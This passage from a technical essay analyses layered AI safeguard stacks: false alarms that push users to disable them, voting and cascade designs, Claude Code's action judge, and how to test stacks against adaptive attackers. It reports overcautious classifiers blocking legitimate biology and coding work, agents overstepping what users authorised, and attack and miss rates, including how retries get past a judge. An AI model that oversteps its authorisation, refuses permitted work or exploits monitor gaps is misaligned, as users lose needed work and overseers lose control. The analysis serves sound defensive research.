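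The 5% includes requests that the classifiers were right to flag, so it is not a false alarm rate. It also averages over users who do very different work. If 4% of sessions concern biology and the classifiers flag nearly all of those, a biologist will be blocked in almost every session, even though the overall figure stays below 5%.

Outside testers found widely varying rates. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 handed about 8% of its tasks to the older model in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the figure was about 35%, and the evaluators reported that the safeguards had flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. Difficult science makes up a much larger share of these tests than of ordinary traffic, so the results don't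 contradict Anthropic's estimate, but they show how the safeguards could affect a scientist.

At first, one of Fable 5's safeguards deliberately weakened answers about the development of leading AI models, and users were not told. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. After a backlash from researchers, Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the safeguard visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic also warned that users might see more false alarms as it refined the classifiers.

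Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because attackers can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be more robust (quoted in Willison, 2026). A hidden safeguard can target a narrower set of requests and cause fewer false alarms. But users can't report or work around a false alarm they don't know about, so a lack of complaints about a hidden safeguard is poor evidence that it rarely makes mistakes.

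The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone on June 12. When the model returned on July 1, it had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Because of the suspension, a drop in usage in June wouldn't show that false alarms had driven people away.

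*False Positives*, from it-daily, describes programmers' reports that Fable 5 wouldn't look for unused lines of code without first switching to Opus. Words such as "unsafe" and "hook" in a project could also trigger a block, even though "unsafe" is a standard keyword in the programming language Rust. These examples show that the classifiers caught harmless requests, but not how often, because people rarely write about requests that went through.

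Anthropic later relaxed the safeguards. For the August biology update mentioned earlier, it rewrote the rules that define prohibited content and retrained the classifier on them. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promised Claude Code users about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that allowed the model to search for software vulnerabilities, so the 60% doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became. Fable 5.2, released in November, still has strong safeguards in both fields, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations doing legitimate work in those fields to expanded access programmes.

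Ordinary users can't turn these classifiers off. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, they can turn off only the automatic switch to Opus, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation instead. They can also rephrase the request, but the classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so something the user didn't write may have triggered the block. If users switch back to Fable 5, the original request may trigger another switch to Opus while it remains in the conversation.

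When users can't turn a safeguard off, frustration is more likely to make them leave. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in a product they were working on. Claude Code found one that needed a one-line fix, but then a safeguard stopped the work. Applying for an exemption required identity documents and a wait of several business days. The engineer instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to confirm the problem and fix it.

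That is one person's account, and there is little evidence of a wider shift. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) doesn't give figures for how many did so. A routing company is in a good position to measure such changes, but it also benefits when customers use several vendors.

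### Do false alarms cause the disabling?

The evidence from Claude Code and Fable 5 can't show how many people would have kept a safeguard if it had raised fewer false alarms. To find out, researchers have to vary the number of false alarms and see whether people keep the safeguard. An experiment with home smoke alarms came close to doing this.

Mueller, Sidman and colleagues (2008), in *Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality*, randomly assigned several hundred homes to receive either ionization or photoelectric alarms. Cooking sets off ionization alarms more easily. Nine months later, about 20% of the ionization alarms no longer worked, compared with about 5% of the photoelectric ones, often because the batteries were missing or the alarms had been disconnected. Because the assignment was random, differences between households are unlikely to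 explain the gap. Nuisance alarms are the most plausible explanation, although the two types differ in other ways too.

Data from cars support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence of cause. In *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2018) checked the settings of cars that owners had brought to dealers for service. Systems that warn of a crash ahead were on in 93% of the cars that had them, but lane-keeping systems were on in only about half. This may be because lane warnings, which can sound whenever a driver drifts or changes lanes without signalling, interrupt more often and with less reason. But drivers may also consider a crash ahead more dangerous, and some systems are easier to turn off than others.

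In software teams, the organisation may remove a tool before individual developers do. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google manages code checkers, which are programs that scan code for likely mistakes. Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if developers see it and choose not to act, even if the warning is technically correct. Checkers that comment on code under review must keep such warnings below 10%, and Google can disable those that don't. The limit is a policy based on experience, so it doesn't show how many developers would otherwise have turned the checkers off. The policy lets Google remove one noisy checker and keep the others, whereas a frustrated user might disable them all.

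There is still no causal evidence on whether false alarms lead users of coding agents to turn guardrails off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that no earlier study had examined how developers decide on individual permission requests as they arise. A direct test would randomly assign users guardrails with different false alarm rates and compare how many in each group turn them off.

Anthropic's change of default offers a rougher test. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made the automated judge the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, while enterprise customers still had to opt in. If people disable safeguards less when they are interrupted less, the share of sessions that bypass permissions should have fallen more on the plans that changed first. Anthropic's post gives figures only from before the change.

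### How much protection is left?

If a stack catches a share c of harmful actions and a share d of users disable it, then:

share of harm stopped overall = c × (1 − d)

If a stack catches 95% of harm but a quarter of users disable it, it stops 71% of harm overall. A stack that catches 89% stops 85% overall if only 5% of users disable it. The stricter stack would stop more harm than this only if fewer than 11% of its users turned it off. These figures are illustrative, though 89% is also the share of dangerous commands that Claude Code's judge blocked in the tester experiment.

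The calculation assumes that people who disable the stack face the same risk as everyone else. The next table relaxes that assumption.

| Risk to users who disable the stack, relative to others | Catches 95%, a quarter disable it | Catches 89%, 5% disable it |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 89% | 88% |
| The same | 71% | 85% |
| Double | 57% | 81% |

The stricter stack does better only if those who disable it face less than about a quarter of the risk others do. That could be true if most of them work in isolated environments. But people with more at stake may not be more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 201 developers, including 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. Those 65 reported approving an agent's actions without close review more often than the others did, for six of seven types of action. Careless approval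 isn't the same as disabling a safeguard, but the result doesn't support the idea that only low-risk users are careless.

The formula also assumes a disabled stack gives no protection, although the model may still refuse harmful instructions. If the model's refusals alone stop 60% of harm, the stricter stack stops 86% overall and the other stops 88%, so most of the difference between them disappears.

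Products differ in how many attacks the model resists without other safeguards. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times. With permissions bypassed and no judge, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in an average of 0.09% of runs. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, they succeeded in 19% of runs with full access and 5.8% with Codex's own judge. Turning off that judge therefore more than tripled the successful attacks, whereas a judge could have stopped very few more against Anthropic's models. These results apply only to the attacks in that test, which the firm had developed against an older Claude model. The test also didn't cover agents that overstep their instructions without an attacker, and users who turn off permission prompts lose a check on those cases too.

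## Which layers are worth adding, and how should their verdicts be combined?

Every extra layer can add false alarms, and too many false alarms may lead people to ignore the stack or turn it off. A developer therefore needs to know how many harmful items each layer catches that the rest of the stack misses, and weigh that against the harmless items it newly blocks, the delay and the running cost.

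### Computing added value

The calculation needs one table of verdicts, with a row for each test item and a column for each layer. The developer then counts how often the new layer disagrees with the existing stack. The counts below are invented.

| Existing stack | New layer | Harmful items | Harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Either verdict | 940 | 300 |
| Lets through | Blocks | 24 | 150 |
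| Lets through | Lets through | 36 | 9,550 |

Under the any-block rule, only the middle row matters. The new layer catches another 2.4% of harmful items and blocks another 1.5% of harmless ones. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, the layer catches 2.4 more of them and raises about 15,000 more false alarms. It is worth adding only if a miss does more damage than about 6,250 false alarms, before counting delay and cost.

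In Yang's tests, the three Claude judges let through 32 harmful actions under the stricter definition of a miss. The GPT-5.5 judge would have caught 13 of them, and the rule layer would have caught 28.

A layer's added value depends on what else is in the stack. If two layers catch the same 50 items and no other layer catches them, removing either one lets none of those items through, so each has an added value of zero, but removing both lets all 50 through. A developer should therefore add or remove one layer at a time and recalculate the added values after each change.

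The order in which layers are added also affects how much each one appears to contribute. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested guardrails that Anthropic had trained on examples generated from written rules about permitted and prohibited content. In a replayed sample of attack prompts from human testers, the attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the model's own safety training, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. The input classifier lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points and the output classifier by 1.5, but the output classifier would probably have lowered it by more if it had been added first. But that prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

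A layer can do well in a test for the wrong reason. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) compared simulated chatbots with different defences. A phrase filter stopped every jailbreak in the test, but so did a set of usage limits that could not recognise jailbreaks. The limits included a cap of five requests a second, which cut off the test's rapid sequences of attacks. On these results, the filter adds nothing against jailbreaks once the limits are in place, but an attacker who sent requests slowly would have only the filter to get past.

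### Layers that interfere with each other

Tabulating each layer's verdicts separately assumes that no layer changes what another one reads. Chen and colleagues tested 66 configurations built from 13 prompt-injection defences and found that some layers did harm mainly by stopping other layers from working properly. The table shows how four of the configurations performed against standard attacks.

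| Layers | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Time per harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13.3% | 15 seconds |
| Content markers + tool filter | 77.5% | 0.4% | 23 seconds |
| Action checker + text cleaner | 50% | 0% | 935 seconds |
| Four layers | 5% | 0% | 11 seconds |

The content markers show the agent where outside text begins and ends, and the tool filter limits which tools it can use. With both in place, the agent used 40% fewer tokens than it did with no defences, so adding a layer can save money. The four-layer stack was fast because its tasks tended to fail early.

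Chen and colleagues examined the 38 harmless tasks that the four-layer stack failed. Layers acting together caused 30 of the failures, and a single layer caused only 6. In one case they traced, a layer that marks untrusted text added its marker to a file's ID, so the agent tried to write to a file that didn't exist. Keeping a record of where cleaned text had come from raised the stack's completion rate from 5% to 35%, and all the standard attacks still failed.

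Bhowmik had a similar problem when first stacking four memory defences. One defence lost its connection to the memory store and failed on every question. This was easy to notice because the defence crashed, but a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

### Any-block, majority vote or unanimity

The next table compares the any-block rule with voting for three layers that each miss 10% of harmful items and raise false alarms on 2% of harmless ones. It assumes their false alarms are independent. The last column uses the earlier mixture of easy and hard harmful items, in which each layer misses 2% of the easy items and 82% of the hard ones, which make up a tenth of the total.

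| The stack blocks an item if | False alarm rate | Miss rate if independent | Miss rate with easy and hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only layer blocks it | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| At least one of three blocks it | 5.9% | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| At least two of three block it | 0.12% | 2.8% | 9.3% |
| All three block it | 0.0008% | 27% | 15% |

A two-of-three vote blocks a harmless item only if at least two layers wrongly flag it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%. A harmful item gets through if at least two layers miss it, which happens to 2.8% of harmful items if the misses are independent. With the mixture, the vote misses 91% of the hard items and 9.3% of all harmful items. That total is hardly better than one layer's miss rate, but the vote still produces 17 times fewer false alarms than one layer.

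Yang's three Claude judges would have behaved much like this. On the stricter count, at least two of them missed 76 of the 560 harmful actions, so a majority vote would have let those 76 (13.6%) through. The Haiku judge alone missed just as many, and the Opus judge missed 61. The any-block rule would have let through 32, but it would also have blocked 18 to 38 of the 379 harmless actions, depending on how much the judges' false alarms overlapped. A majority vote would have blocked at most 19 harmless actions.

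Voting also fails when only one layer can detect the danger. If a harmful request arrives as an image and two of the three guards process only text, those two will always outvote the guard that can process the image. The any-block rule therefore suits layers that check different content, while voting suits layers that check the same content but make mistakes on different inputs.

Asking the same judge several times removes only its random mistakes. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol had six copies of one model check each answer from a customer service bot, and accepted an answer only if at least four approved it. Under one attack, the bot revealed a password in 22% of its answers without the checkers and in 3.2% of accepted answers with them.

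Watts and Sokol had predicted 2.2% by assuming that every bad answer was equally likely to win approval, and 4.2% by allowing some to be more convincing than others. On a second task, a maths problem, the simpler assumption gave an almost exact prediction. The choice of assumption matters more at very low failure rates. For the bot, the predicted cost of reaching one failure in a trillion is 41 times that of an unchecked answer under the simpler assumption, and 160 times under the other. Nobody has tested either of these predictions, and both are based on only 50 sample answers.

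### Setting thresholds under one false alarm budget

The any-block rule has fewer misses in the comparison above because it is allowed far more false alarms. A fairer comparison sets the same limit on false alarms for every rule and lets the developer adjust the thresholds to meet it.

Suppose the whole stack may flag at most 2% of harmless items. Harmless items' scores follow a bell curve, and harmful items score higher on average by an amount that depends on how hard they are to detect. The three layers are equally accurate, and one alone would again miss 10% of harmful items.

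| Combination | False alarm rate allowed for each layer | Miss rate if independent | Miss rate with easy and hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Any-block, three layers | 0.67% | 0.7% | 7.5% |
| Two of three | 8.4% | 0.2% | 6.4% |
| Average of the three scores | Not applicable | 0.01% | 5.3% |

The any-block rule now does worse than the vote because each layer has to be much less sensitive to stay within the budget. Averaging does best because three scores just below the blocking threshold still count as evidence. These results depend on the bell curves and on all three layers reading the same content, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison with real scores. In every row with three layers, however, the hard items raise the miss rate far more than changing the rule does.

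Splitting the false-alarm budget equally among layers is rarely best. Suppose that allowing layer A another 0.5 percentage points of false alarms would let it catch 30 more harmful items, 28 of which layer B already catches. Allowing B the same increase would let it catch 10 more, all of which A misses. The stack would then gain 10 catches if the increase went to B and only 2 if it went to A, even though A improves more when each layer is tested separately.

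Sharma and colleagues set the input and output thresholds of their improved classifiers jointly. Of the combinations they tried, they kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while the full system stayed within three limits. It could add at most 0.5 percentage points of false alarms on longer WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, and its false alarm rate on single WildChat queries could not exceed 5%. Using several limits prevents a low rate on one kind of traffic from hiding a high rate on another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set four layers' thresholds separately, at 1% each, which gave them no control over the stack's total false alarm rate.

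### Cascades

In a cascade, a sensitive layer that needs little compute checks everything and passes only what it flags to a slower, more accurate judge. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, which used a low-compute first step to discard most of the picture. They also cite work in which a probe followed by a language model kept most of the language model's accuracy while using little more compute than the probe alone.

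The average cost per item is the first stage's cost plus the second stage's cost times the share of items the first stage flags. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' cascades, the first stage cost about a third as much to run as the second and flagged about 10% of traffic, so the total was about 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the cost of running the second stage on everything.

Overlapping errors have opposite effects in a cascade and under the any-block rule. A cascade misses a harmful item if either stage lets it through. Two stages that each miss 10% of harmful items therefore miss 19% together if their misses are independent, but only 10% if they miss the same items. A cascade can't catch anything that its judge would miss alone.

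A cascade blocks a harmless item only if both stages flag it, so adding a judge helps less when it shares the first stage's false alarms. Suppose the first stage flags 8.5% of harmless items and the judge alone would block 2%. If their errors are independent, the cascade blocks 0.17% of harmless items. If their false alarms have a correlation of 0.2, it blocks 0.95%, more than five times as many.

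### The action classifier in Claude Code

The two stages of Claude Code's automated judge receive the same input except for the final instruction. The system can reuse its processing of the shared input, so the second stage needs little computation beyond its own reasoning.

Although the two stages in Anthropic's test have much in common, the second cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the first had flagged, cutting the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also released about 11% of the flagged actions in which the agent had overstepped, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

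In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Another judge reading the same messages might well make the same mistake.

These figures describe the judge as Anthropic first reported it. Anthropic later gave it more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and added rules for data theft that a user's permission can't override. In tests with synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic's August post doesn't give a new false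 alarm rate, so it's unclear whether the new version also causes more interruptions.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an October version of Claude Code with the same basic design, which combines built-in rules with a two-stage classifier. By November 12, the automated judge was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

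The 17% miss rate covers only actions that reach the judge. Edits to files inside the project skip it, on the reasoning that developers can review and undo them later. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole system on tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised. The system missed 81% of 253 actions that changed something, largely because file edits bypassed the judge, according to OwnYourAI's summary of the paper. The tasks were chosen to be difficult, so 81% isn't an estimate for ordinary use, but the result shows that a layer's added value can depend more on which actions reach it than on how accurately it judges them.

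### Constitutional Classifiers and their successors

The first Constitutional Classifiers followed the any-block rule. After the 44% prototype, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and used smaller models. The new version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Fewer than 5% of synthetic jailbreaks got through, compared with 86% without classifiers. With broader rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method had a false alarm rate of about 1.74%.

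Cunningham and colleagues then compared four systems. Compute in the table is the cost of the safeguards relative to the older pair of classifiers.

| System | Compute | Production traffic refused | Serious breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 28% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
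| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The clearest improvement is in compute. The probe in the last system uses almost no compute, and the separate classifier runs on only 5.5% of traffic. Only some of the reduction came from cascading. The cascade of two classifiers used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but switching to the more efficient second-stage classifier without a cascade would have cut compute threefold.

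The improvement in refusals is less clear. The older design refused 0.073% of traffic in this comparison, far less than the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. Their figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the cascade before it. Its breach rate was lower, but that rate is based on a single breach, so chance could explain the difference.

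The final system also combines evidence differently from Claude Code. When the probe flags an exchange, the system averages the two scores instead of relying on the classifier alone, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier. A high probe score can therefore outweigh a moderately low classifier score.

### Responses milder than a block

Besides blocking an item or letting it through, a stack can pass the request to a weaker model, attach a warning, ask the user what they meant, or have the model try again. These responses usually disrupt harmless requests less than blocking does, but they may also prevent less of the harm from dangerous ones.

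Suppose letting a harmful request through does 1,000 units of harm and blocking a harmless one does 10. Blocking is better than letting the request through once the chance that it is harmful exceeds about 1%. Now suppose a weaker model could answer instead. This would prevent 90% of the harm from a harmful request and do only 2 units of harm if the request is harmless.

| Chance that the request is harmful | Best response |
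|---|---|
| Below 0.2% | Let it through |
| 0.2% to 7.4% | Use the weaker model |
| Above 7.4% | Block it |

The weaker model handles many requests that the stack would have blocked, but it also handles requests that the stack would have let through. A developer who adds a milder response should therefore expect interventions to be more frequent as well as milder. If the weaker model could prevent only half the harm, blocking would be better above about 1.6%.

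Anthropic's handover from Fable 5 to an Opus model is a response of this kind. A fallback can also change another guardrail without its developer noticing. Yang asked for Claude Opus 5 as a judge, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches of test actions. Twelve of these switches followed a refusal, and 36 were visible only in the model name recorded with each response. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in one test set and 32% in another. A developer whose judge runs on someone else's service should record which model gave each verdict.

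Letting an agent try again after a block, as Claude Code does, makes a false alarm less disruptive but also gives a determined agent more chances. If the judge misses 17% of overstepping actions and its errors are independent, an agent that makes three such attempts before the system calls in the user would get at least one through 43% of the time. If the judge always gave similar attempts the same verdict, the figure would stay at 17%. Correlated verdicts therefore make the system safer here, unlike in a stack of layers.

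A chatbot can write a new answer without showing the user a refusal. Watts and Sokol's bot discarded 137 of 1,137 answers this way, only one of them wrongly. But the extra answers and checks take time and money. In their maths task, each accepted answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one.

Asking the user could reduce Claude Code's misses, since most of them concern what the user agreed to, but the reduction might be small. If Claude Code asked whenever the first stage flagged an action and the second cleared it, about 8% of harmless actions would trigger a question, or 16 in a session with 200 checked actions. The questions would cover about 10 percentage points of the 17% miss rate. If users stopped dangerous actions only as often as Anthropic's testers did, 13.6% of the time, the miss rate would fall to about 15.6%. People might pay more attention to a specific question about what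 they meant than to a routine permission prompt, but the developer would have to ask far fewer than 16 questions per session to find out.

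## How can a stack be tested before anyone relies on it?

A developer can test a stack in six steps:

1. Decide which verdicts count as stopping an item.
2. Run every layer, and the model with no guardrails, on the same harmful and harmless items.
3. Count how often the layers make errors on the same items.
4. Run the assembled stack on both sets of items.
5. Repeat the attacks with an attacker who adapts to the stack.
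6. Keep measuring after release.

Testing each layer separately takes less work than testing the assembled stack, and it shows which layers have any effect. It can't replace testing the assembled stack, because Alotaibi and Ahmed's stacks let through more attacks and refused more harmless requests than the separate tests predicted.

### Deciding what counts as a stop

A layer may block an item, refer it to a human, attach a warning or hand it to a weaker model. The developer should decide how to count each of these actions before seeing any results, because the choice can determine which layer looks best.

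Five of Yang's conclusions depended on whether the GPT-5.5 judge's 47 "review" verdicts on harmful actions counted as catches or misses.

| | Reviews count as catches | Reviews count as misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 judge's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its miss correlation (φ) with the Claude judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.33 or more |
| Harmful actions it adds to the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
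| Multiplication-equivalent layers when paired with a Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which a rule layer with a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

This judge looks far more accurate than the others, and less correlated with them, if reviews count as catches. If they count as misses, it is only slightly better than the Opus judge, which missed 10.9%.

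If a human reviewer stops a share r of the harmful items that reach them, the judge's misses come to 8 + 47 × (1 − r). A reviewer who stops 90% would leave about 13 misses, a miss rate of 2.3%. One who stops 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, would leave about 49, or 8.7%. A developer who hasn't measured r should report both extremes. If a review counts as a catch on a harmful item, it must also count as a false alarm on a harmless one.

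### Running every layer on the same items

Each layer should judge every item, including those an earlier layer would block in deployment. Otherwise the developer can't tell which errors the layers share. The model should also be tested on the same items without guardrails, because it refuses some of them on its own.

The developer should also log which component refused each request. A guard that blocks a request usually returns a fixed message instead of the model's answer, so separating its refusals from the model's takes no extra testing. Zhang and colleagues did this for WildGuard in front of two models, using harmful requests disguised as code or formal logic. The guard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 requests, and the models refused another 34 to 44. The guard therefore produced only 41% to 45% of the refusals, but a reader who saw only the combined total would have attributed all of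 them to the guard.

That share doesn't measure how much harm the guard prevented, since the model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. Comparing results with and without the guard measures that harm reduction, and WildGuard lowered the attacks' success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues then gave WildGuard the plain request behind each disguise. It blocked 98 of 100, and the measured benefit rose to between 38 and 59 points. No guard in real use would receive that text, because an attacker sends only the disguised version. Testing a guard on the plain request is an easy mistake to make, since some test programs store only one prompt for each item instead of keeping the disguised prompt and the plain request separate.

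The written descriptions that Yang hid from the judges could have caused a similar leak. On the set of 189 cloud-related and similar actions, showing the descriptions to the DeepSeek judge cut its misses under the stricter definition from 7 to 0 and its false alarm rate from 22% to 9%. A developer should therefore check that each layer receives only what it would receive in use.

The developer should also log which model gave each verdict, since an older Claude Opus answered 50 of the 112 batches for one of Yang's judges. Yang had planned to keep only the verdicts of whichever version answered most batches. That would have left 279 of the 560 harmful actions with verdicts from all five layers, so Yang used the full set and reported the change.

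Even the same version can behave differently under different conditions. A judge recorded as Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised false alarms on 6 of 379 harmless actions in one of Yang's runs and on 76 in another. The runs differed in instructions, batch sizes and how Yang delivered the actions. In a separate check on 100 actions per judge, judging them one at a time instead of in batches of ten changed 10% to 16% of the verdicts. A miss rate measured in large batches may not hold when a judge rules on one action at a time.

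### Counting joint errors

These runs produce a table with a row for each item, a column for each layer, and a column for the unprotected model. For every combination of layers, the developer counts the harmful items that every layer in the combination missed. Counting only pairs isn't enough for three or more layers, as explained earlier.

Correlation between guardrails needs to be measured separately on harmless items, because it can differ from the correlation on harmful ones. Yang's rule layer and the DeepSeek judge showed little correlation on harmful actions, with a φ of about 0.06. On 246 harmless actions, each raised 17 false alarms, and 6 of these were on the same actions, compared with about 1 expected if their errors were independent. All six were commands that resembled data theft or network probing. Six items are too few to conclude much about DeepSeek in general.

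### How many items are enough?

If none of n harmful test items gets past every layer, the 95% upper bound on the joint miss rate is about 3/n. With a true joint miss rate of p, the chance of seeing no joint misses is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. Drug safety researchers use this "rule of three" to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

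To show that a stack's joint miss rate is below 0.1%, testers need to run about 3,000 harmful items through it with no joint misses. Each joint miss raises the number of items needed.

| Joint misses found | 95% upper bound | Items needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

Yang's rule layer and four judges all missed the same 2 of 560 actions. That is 0.36%, but the upper bound is about 1.1%.

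A good stack can also easily fail a test with 3,000 items. If its true joint miss rate is 0.05%, half the target, it has only a 22% chance of producing no joint misses. With 10,500 items and up to five joint misses allowed, the same stack would pass 57% of the time. The developer should choose the number of items in advance, because someone who keeps adding items until the result looks good will pass bad stacks too often.

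These calculations assume that the items are independent, but rewordings of the same attack are not. Suppose a developer writes 300 attacks in ten versions each, and results for versions of the same attack have a correlation of 0.5. The 3,000 items then provide only as much information as 3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 545, independent items, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%. The bound also applies only to the mix of attacks in the test.

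Tests on harmless items usually aim to measure the false alarm rate, not to show that it is near zero. Measuring a 2% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 items. A developer needs that many for each important kind of traffic, because false alarm rates vary so much between them.

### Why a small test can't show independence

Suppose two layers each miss 10 of 1,000 harmful items and have no misses in common. This result fits independence, which predicts 0.1 joint misses, but it is weak evidence because only ten items show how the second layer handles the first layer's misses. Catching all ten is compatible with a miss rate of up to 26% on such items, compared with 1% under independence. The φ could therefore be as high as 0.25, and the joint miss rate could be 26 times what multiplying the two layers' miss rates predicts.

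To show independence, a developer first has to say how much correlation would be acceptable. Yang used 560 harmful items and, as described earlier, required the odds ratio to fall between 0.5 and 2. By a standard approximation, two truly independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful items would need about 2,200 items for an 80% chance of passing that test, or about 180,000 if each layer missed 1%.

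Most developers care about how much gets through the stack, though, and don't need to show that its layers are independent. A test of 3,000 items with no joint miss puts an upper limit on how much gets through, whether or not the layers are correlated.

### Errors by the grader

Testers also have to judge whether each answer that got through was harmful. Researchers usually use a language model for this, and its mistakes affect the measured miss rate.

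Alotaibi and Ahmed checked their grader by sending it the same prompt more than once, on settings meant to make its answers as repeatable as possible. In 4.7% of 6,474 pairs of calls, its two verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded differed. Two layers that passed on the same answer could therefore get different results. To prevent this, Alotaibi and Ahmed had the grader judge each distinct answer five times and applied the majority verdict wherever that answer appeared.

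Repetition doesn't help when the grader refuses to give a verdict, as it did on 240 of 8,003 responses, apparently because it was itself trained to avoid harmful material. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a second grader from another developer to settle these cases. Of the 240 refusals, 197 came under the more successful of the two adaptive attacks, and 152 of those 197 responses were successful attacks. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have understated the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each layer except the guard model, which blocked nearly everything.

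One of the researchers then read 618 responses without seeing the graders' verdicts, mostly ones on which the first grader had refused or given split verdicts. The researcher judged 494 to be successful attacks, compared with 402 for the automated graders. On the split verdicts, the researcher agreed with the grader's majority no more often than chance. These cases were unusually difficult, and one person labelled them all. Replacing the automated labels with the human ones raised the attack success rate by at most 6 points for any layer and didn't change the main conclusion about correlation.

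Adding graders doesn't remove the errors they share. Hossain and colleagues calculate that a unanimous vote from the ten judges in their open-weight panel carries only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent votes. A developer therefore needs some human labels to estimate the grader's error rates and correct for them, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends. The paper adds that comparing two systems is riskier than measuring one, because the grader may make different errors on each.

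### Testing and attacking the assembled stack

A test of the assembled stack should use the order, thresholds and model versions that the developer plans to release, and it should run more than once. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 700 prompts through the same layers again, with the model set to choose the most likely next token every time, and 6.3% of the responses still changed. When two tokens are almost equally likely, small differences in how the computer groups its calculations can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then changes too. A difference between two stacks means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same stack.

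The developer should compare the stack with its best single layer as well as with the unprotected model. If the stack lets through as many test attacks as its best layer does alone, the other layers add no protection against those attacks, but they still add false alarms, delay and cost.

An adaptive attacker should then target the whole stack with at least two methods, because a layer that stops one kind of attack may be weak against another, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model was. Each attack needs several runs with different random choices. In an earlier version of their study, attacks on different layers shared the same random choices. If neither layer affected the search, the attacks repeated each other step for step, which created a correlation unrelated to the layers.

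A failed attack shows only that the attacker found nothing in the tries allowed. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven layers around Llama 2 blocked all 300 attempts. The rule of three would suggest an upper bound of 1% on the attack's success rate, but it assumes independent attempts, and these were three runs at the same 100 requests. A different attack or a longer search might also have succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that they found no successful attack within the stated search budget, which for that method was typically 720 candidate prompts per request.

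If the developer fixes the misses that the attacker found, the same prompts can confirm the fixes but can no longer measure the miss rate. Measuring it again requires attacks that nobody used to improve the stack.

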